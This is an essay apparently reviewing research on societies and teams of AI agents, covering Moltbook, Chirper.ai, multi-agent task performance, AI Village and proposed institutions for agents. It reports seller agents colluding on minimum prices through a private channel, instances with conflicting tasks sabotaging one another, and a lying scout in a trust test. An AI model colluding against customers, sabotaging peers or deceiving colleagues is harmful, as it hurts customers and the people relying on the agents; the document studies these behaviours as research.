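| Conversation | The first comment typically arrives within 16 seconds | Fewer than one comment in 1,000 answers a reply to another comment |
| Influence | A few agents stand out each day | Different agents stand out on different days |
| Shared subjects | Agents comment on one another's posts | Their later posts don't become more similar to those posts |

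### How much people wrote

People may have written much of what made Moltbook famous, or at least told their agents to write it. Ning Li tried to detect this from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only when its program activates it should do so fairly regularly, whereas an owner may prompt it at any time. Li measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same mean, give about 1.4.

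Li classified agents below 0.5 as automatic and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the automatic range, 54.8% fell in the human-influenced range, and the rest were unclear.

The forced restart provided a test of the classification, because Moltbook had reset every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all agents. Li concludes that human-driven agents returned first, which would support the classification. But the 36.9% comes from the first version of Li's paper, which used less data. The revised figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller but still large. Owners who reconnected their agents quickly were also paying attention, but they did not necessarily write the posts.

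Li's dates are also inconsistent. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours but puts the restart on 3 February, which would make it 68 hours. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44-hour figure, and Li, Li and Zhou recorded about 164,000 comments and replies that day. If the restart was on 2 February, the agents Li counted as the first to return came back about a day after it. Elsewhere, Li writes that automatic agents resumed before the owners did, the opposite of the main conclusion.

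The timing measure probably also misclassifies many automatic agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time, its coefficient is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which is too irregular to count as automatic even though nobody prompted the agent. The outage also adds one very long gap between posts. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it, would have a coefficient of about 1.5 unless the calculation excluded the outage. This might partly explain why Li classed 39% of agents as automatic in a short period after the restart but only 15.3% over the full two weeks.

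Li also traced six famous themes, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, to the first agents that posted about them. None of those agents was clearly automatic, but Li could classify only four of them. If 15.3% of all agents are automatic, four random agents would include no automatic ones about half the time. Hostile posts about humans fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterwards. Li sees this as a sign that such posts needed human effort, though the joke may also have lost its novelty.

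Other evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on this classification. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents would show the same pattern without any prompting if they ran on laptops that their owners closed at night. They also found signs of common control, such as matching names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

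*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that public records alone can't show how far owners steered the rest. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked owners directly how they guided their agents, and according to its subtitle, humans kept the agents' output novel. People influence even the posts that nobody prompted. Before the outage, 17% of posts contained phrases like "my human", which appears in the instructions that Moltbook gave every agent.

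### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a site similar to X, gives owners much less influence over their agents. It opened in April 2023 and at first ran on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). A person writes a short description of a character, and the site runs the agent without further instructions. The agent repeatedly chooses from a list of actions, such as posting, searching, replying or following another agent.

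Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed about 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 of these agents over a year. They found homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to form links. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow others whose posts already resembled their own. This differs from socialisation because agents can follow similar agents without changing.

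But the similarity between linked agents also increased about sixfold over a year, even among agents that had started without a description. Hashemi and Macy interpret this as social influence, but they compared newer links with older ones. Linked agents would also have grown more alike if all agents on the site were becoming more similar, perhaps because the underlying models changed.

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, handled this problem better. They had a language model score each agent's posts every week by how masculine or feminine the language was, and then modelled the change from one week to the next:

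Δ*X*ᵢₜ = *φX*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *γM*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *α*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *X*ᵢₜ is the score of agent *i* in week *t*, and *M* is the average score of the agents it follows. *φ* measures an agent's tendency to return to its usual style, and *γ* measures how strongly the agents it follows influence it. *α*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between agents, *τ*ₜ accounts for changes across the whole site that week, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Fadaei and colleagues found that agents both chose to follow similar agents and then moved towards the ones they followed. This is the best evidence from either site that agents influence each other, though it concerns only one feature of their language.

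### Why the two sites differ

Differences in memory might explain the contrast, but sources disagree about whether Chirper.ai's agents have memory. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having individual memory and Chirper.ai's as lacking it, which would make the contrast more puzzling. Hashemi and Macy say that each agent on Chirper.ai remembers its past posts and actions. If they are right, agents on both sites have some memory, so having memory can't by itself explain the difference. The content of that memory may still matter, since an agent can remember its own posts without remembering whom it met.

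A better possible explanation is that the studies were too short. The main studies of Moltbook cover between nine days and three weeks, and influence that builds up over a year could be too small to notice in that time. But the 100-day study of Moltbook's communities also attributes its results more to agents being drawn to communities that suit them than to agents changing to fit in, so the length of the studies may not be the whole explanation.

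The sites also differ in how often agents meet the same partners. On Chirper.ai, agents can follow one another, and a follow lasts until someone cancels it. Ning Li found that 86% of first contacts on Moltbook came from an agent commenting on a new post with few votes, and fewer than 1% from one agent mentioning another. Agents that meet this way may never meet again. Repeated meetings are the main condition for returning favours, and without them agents have little chance to influence each other.

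Hashemi and Macy report that following on Chirper.ai is about as reciprocal as in human networks, but they counted follows, while the studies of Moltbook counted comments. Fadaei and colleagues found that mutual following increased during the year, but their networks kept every past follow, so no mutual link could disappear. Repeated contact and these choices of method probably explain more of the contrast between the sites than memory does.

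### What would count as socialisation

Researchers could distinguish socialisation from the alternatives by moving agents between communities. Suppose they start 200 agents with the same model, the same instructions and an empty memory. They randomly assign half to a community whose members always list their sources, and half to one whose members never do. After a month, they move all the agents to a new site with no established habit either way. If the first group still lists sources more often than the second, the difference must come from the communities where they spent the month. If the difference disappears within a day, the agents were only conforming to the posts they were reading, as agents did when they read lists of one another's opinions.

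She would also need a third group that reads the same well-sourced posts but never interacts with anyone. Agents might learn the habit just by reading the posts, as they might from a textbook, but socialisation requires the interaction itself to make a difference. If the habit vanished when she deleted the agents' saved memories, it would still count as socialisation, because an agent has nowhere else to keep what it learns from others.

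## Groups of AI agents at shared work

Unlike agents on Moltbook and Chirper.ai, which have little to do together, agents at work share a task. If several of them can do it better than one, they have a reason to associate even without a social drive. Whoever runs the agents usually has that reason first, since a company can choose whether to assemble a team or give the whole job to one agent.

### When a team beats one agent

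*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. The researchers, mostly at Google, used nine models from three companies and four kinds of team. In one kind, a coordinator divided the work and combined the results. In another, the members never communicated, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the other two, members could talk to one another directly. A team was allowed the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member could take fewer. The table gives average success rates for single agents and for the first two kinds of team.

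| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read a company's filings while another reads the news about it. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide, because each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting was worth assigning, since looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the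 inventory.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is hard to separate from the effect of sequence, because single agents did well at Minecraft and badly at finance. On office tasks, however, one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and a team whose members talked directly still reached 66%. On command-line tasks, one agent succeeded only 34% of the time, yet adding a coordinator made the results worse. The 45% figure is therefore a rough guide at best, and it comes from teams of no more than four agents.

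Later research has made the case for teams look weaker, but it has also clarified when they might help. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well or better unless something impaired its use of its context. This is expected in theory because a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an agent that made perfect use of its context would gain nothing by passing notes to another agent.

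Real agents don't make perfect use of a long context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when that matters. Suppose each earlier step still in an agent's context raises its chance of failing at the next step by *a*. Suppose also that each handoff to a fresh agent adds a chance *h* of failure, because the note leaves something out or takes up space itself. Small chances roughly add up, so over *L* steps a single agent accumulates an extra risk of

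*a*(0 + 1 + … + (*L* − 1)) = *aL*(*L* − 1)/2.

A chain of agents that take one step each accumulates *h*(*L* − 1) instead. The chain is more reliable if

*L* > 2*h*/*a*.

Anchan and Sen give the example of checking a ledger, with one transaction per step. With their illustrative values, *a* is 0.2% and *h* is about 2.15%, so a handoff after every step is worthwhile for tasks of 22 steps or more. If context length did no harm, *a* would be zero and handoffs would never be worthwhile.

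Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Some transactions reversed earlier ones and identified them only by a code, so an agent needed either the earlier text or a good note. From separate measurements of the two drawbacks, the researchers predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 transactions. The chain did better at all three lengths, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. But the researchers tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover at 10 is untested.

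How the work is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which an agent had to follow investors' transactions through long tables of prices. An expert's division of the task raised GPT-5's score from 57 to 96.5, whereas automated methods of building teams added at most 6.6 points. The same division raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because that model was too weak to handle even the small pieces.

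An agent can clear its own context and carry on from its notes, as Engram's agents do, so needing a fresh context isn't by itself a reason for agents to work together. A single agent can also sometimes do a job that needs many skills. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a team's performance using far fewer tokens. This works until the library contains too many skills that are easy to confuse.

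Teams still have one advantage over a single agent, because they can do several things at once. This helps most when no agent has to wait for another. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares teams of agents to networks of computers, which lose time to slow machines and to conflicting versions of the same data. An owner in a hurry may still choose a team despite those delays. Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, so they asked whether to divide a given amount of work, not whether many more agents could finish it much sooner.

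### Forty-five agents and a forum

Many agents can search for security flaws at once. In a study from August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were valid and new. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and used 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 and used 6.5 million tokens.

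The group found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens and the separate agents about three, but the separate agents had to search the core code of each project, while the group could look anywhere and found about half its vulnerabilities outside the core. Counting only those in the core, the group found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. That figure slightly understates the group's rate in the core, because it includes tokens the group spent elsewhere. The group also missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found.

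The agents used their freedom to build their own tools, and they came to specialise in different kinds of vulnerability, although they all ran on the same model with the same prompt. An agent that has spent hours on one kind of flaw has context that the others lack, much as the potter in Griffiths's argument knows more about clay than the farmer does. These differences give copies a reason to consult one another that they didn't have at the start.

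Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in future. This experiment can't confirm that, because the agents had a forum and could also search anywhere. Letting 45 agents search anywhere without a forum would show how much the forum contributed.

A forum doesn't guarantee specialisation, either. Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although they could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into the same failures. One reason for the difference may be that the bug hunters got no credit for a vulnerability someone else had already reported, which gave them a reason to look where others hadn't, while nobody told the second group that repeating a project would make it less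 impressive.

### A game with too many builders

One bug hunter's failure does little harm to the others. Programmers who share a project depend on one another much more, and Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. It told some groups only to form teams, and gave others a list of teams to form, such as core programming and play testing. In a third version, one agent was the chief executive and assigned work to the rest.

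None of this made much difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. This is weak evidence against hierarchy, because when every game fails, it is hard to tell whether one way of organising the work is better than another. The elected leaders in the simulated fishery did help their groups, but they had more than a title, which by itself gives its holder no information. They could see everyone's catch and had a much simpler plan to recommend.

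The model the agents ran on made more difference than how they were organised. Agents proposed changes to the shared code through pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups merged few of their requests. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents often worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

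Agents that keep to their own files are following a kind of convention, which may be a sensible one. Anthropic points out that people spend time in meetings before they build anything, whereas passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. If explaining a half-finished combat system to another agent takes as many tokens as finishing it, an agent does better to finish it. This causes problems later, when the combat system and the map have to work together and no agent understands both.

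### Sellers who didn't compete

Agents can also coordinate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, customers go to the cheapest seller. If everyone charges $15 for something that costs them $10, a seller that charges $14.99 takes all the customers. The others then undercut it, and the price falls towards $10.

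Sellers who expect to meet again can avoid this. Let *n* be their number and *w* the chance of another round. While everyone keeps the price high, each seller gets 1/*n* of the total profit per round, or 1/(*n*(1 − *w*)) of one round's profit on average over the whole game. A seller that undercuts the rest gets nearly the whole profit once and, if a price war follows, nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price therefore pays if

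*w* > 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers need a chance of more than two thirds that the game will continue, and eight need more than seven eighths. Like the condition for returning favours, this requires only that the sellers have a goal and are likely enough to play again, even if they don't like each other.

When Anthropic's seller agents had a private channel, they used it to collude. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices exactly by reading a public list. Copies with identical costs might pick the same price even without seeing the list, so a useful test would be to change one seller's price and see whether the others follow.

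The copies' similarity could also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that allowed communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

The sellers in the pricing game trusted one another enough to raise their profits, which would have come at their customers' expense. A company that uses agents to negotiate with suppliers wants them to cooperate with its own staff and compete with everyone else, but the game gives no evidence that agents make this distinction on their own.

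### Facts that only one agent has

The most obvious reason for agents to talk is that they often hold different information. Anthropic tested how well groups of four agents combine what they know by giving them choices such as which candidate to hire. Suppose all four agents know the same three facts in favour of Alice, and each also knows one fact in favour of Ben that the others don't. Each agent has more reasons to hire Alice, but the group as a whole has four reasons to hire Ben and three to hire Alice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose wrongly because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

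After discussion, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of the 400 trials with Mythos 5. With the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%, which is worse than chance because there were only two options. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the facts weren't too difficult. Either agents didn't mention the facts that mattered, or the other agents in their group didn't give those facts enough weight.

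These results support the idea that one mind can replace a group if it can have all the information. When an owner can put every fact into one context, a discussion among four agents is a poor substitute for doing so. Agents from companies that keep their records private can't pool their facts this way.

In another test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent that this could happen. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could use contradictions to work out which scout was unreliable. When the lying was most frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

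In one test, an agent that believes everyone will follow the liar, while in the other, an agent that doubts anyone who disagrees with the majority will ignore the colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a more capable model can judge each report on its merits, at least when the liar's reports contradict someone else's.

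### A thousand mathematicians who needn't trust each other

Computer-checked mathematics largely removes the problem of trust. When a proof is written in a language called Lean, a program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether the agent that wrote it is reliable. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in this form. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

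Even with the checker, the agents in early attempts lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped to build the solution. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts still needed a proof.

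Agents can work on dependent parts of a long proof at the same time, which is unusual for what looks like the kind of sequential task on which teams do badly. Once the team has agreed on the exact statement of a theorem, one agent can use it while another is still trying to prove it. Prove2Me makes this easy by keeping statements and proofs in separate files. The builders of the fantasy game couldn't divide their work this way, because nobody could describe a fun combat system precisely enough for another builder to rely on it.

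Two months later, Anthropic repeated the task with far less human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer it. The team used a third as many tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database.

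People still did much of the organising beforehand. They chose the lead, told it to divide the work, and supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the approach and 47 results from the earlier project. During the run, a program sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. The model was also newer, so team size alone can't explain the speed. At least ten times as many agents finished about nine times as fast, which by itself suggests no great gain from each extra agent.

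The company Axiom Math kept people more closely involved in a still larger project. For 24 days its staff directed dozens of agents as they formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians had proved in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 significant departures from the published arguments, which the project had to resolve. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the plan the agents received at the start.

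A Chinese team has worked on the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria, described in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). The system runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. The system also records failed attempts so that later agents don't repeat them, and hands doubtful cases to people.

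These projects meet the tests for a social structure more clearly than most simulated towns do. Each agent has its own state, the shared record (a graph or database) outlasts any one agent's run, and the record's contents determine what the next agent does. But the people in charge set the goal and provided the record, and the arrangement ended when the proof was complete.

### A small group that kept going

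The agents in AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, have worked together for far longer than is usual. Sage gave a handful of agents from competing companies their own computers and a shared group chat. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. The agents keep written memories, so each can work the next day with another agent whose habits it has noted.

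This makes the village a good place to look for lasting working relationships, but their causes are hard to identify there because Sage has changed the goals and models along the way, and there is no comparison village in which the agents forget one another every night. A researcher with such a comparison could check whether agents that remember their colleagues divide work better, or rely less on those that have let them down.

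### Institutions that agents lack

Besides their own judgement of whom to trust, people have reputations to protect, courts to settle disputes and colleagues who remember how they behaved. Anthropic observes that agents so far have no equivalents. In its experiments, a record of past reports would have exposed the lying scout sooner. A court can protect a lone witness, so one might have made the group listen to the agent with the decisive fact. The three instances with conflicting tasks might also have taken their dispute to a court instead of sabotaging one another. In many of the episodes that ended well, they did ask for a human to intervene.

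Reputation matters most among agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. According to the biologist Martin Nowak, helping can persist among them if the chance of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, an agent has to know the reputations of more than a third of the strangers it meets for helping to persist. It can learn these reputations from records kept by others.

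The record is useless if a cheat can return under a new name. An operator can start a new agent in seconds, much faster than a person can move to another town, and one operation on Moltbook posted under 136 names. Newcomers could start with no trust, but that would be hard on honest ones. Alternatively, the record could be tied to the agent's owner, who is harder to replace.

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes a full set of institutions for agents that meet on the open internet. The plan is based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every lasting social system has to do four things: obtain resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Each task is divided into the same four, which gives 16 institutions, including a legislature, a court and a body that imposes heavier penalties for repeated offences.

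Ruan then divided the 16 into 64 functions and checked which of them exist around OpenClaw, the program that runs many of Moltbook's agents. At most about 12 of the 64 (19%) did. Most of those were technical, such as ways to pay or to find other agents, and Ruan found almost no active government.

The list helps identify what is missing, but it describes what human societies need. One of the 16 institutions is "kinship and socialisation", and Ruan counts its absence from existing rules on AI as a gap. Agents have no children to bring up, and most of their own socialisation is done by developers during training. A court for agents has a clearer purpose, because agents with different owners already have disputes.

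Anthropic's own proposal has two parts. The first is to put agents in environments that exert the kind of social pressure that evolution exerted on people. An agent might then learn to weigh a colleague's motives without anyone telling it to. The second is to redesign shared systems for members that can copy and improve themselves. Anthropic gives less detail than Ruan, though it suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using a shared resource.

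The two proposals fail in different ways. Training puts a lesson in the weights, so every new instance has it, but the lesson may be too broad. An agent that learns to cooperate with its colleagues may also cooperate with competing sellers, and training in teamwork may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Written institutions are easier to correct, but agents may find ways around them. Ruan raises this objection too, citing research in which deception evolved among competing agents. Ruan replies that the plan is a specification of what a society of agents needs, not a prediction that they will obey. Penalties and cryptography would have to enforce the rules.

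A more basic difficulty is that many penalties depend on memory. A fine deters people because they remember it or expect it. An agent's next instance won't know about the fine unless someone has recorded it. Even within a single run, an agent can stop following a rule it was given at the start. In one of Anchan and Sen's tests, the instructions required the answer on a separate final line. The model always complied when the context was short, but after about 63,000 tokens of other text it left out the line a quarter of the time. When it did, it usually still had the right answer.

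Some rules don't depend on the agent's memory. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof even if the agent doesn't remember its last rejection, and a bank can refuse every payment over the limit. Such rules work where a program can recognise a breach, but no program can reliably detect whether a colleague withheld an important fact or whether a seller's price reflects a secret agreement.

If an agent won't remember a penalty, the penalty has to reach someone who will. A fine on the owner can work because the owner can change the agent's instructions or stop using it. Other traders would then rely on the owner's reputation, as they would if a firm sent a temporary worker to market for a day.
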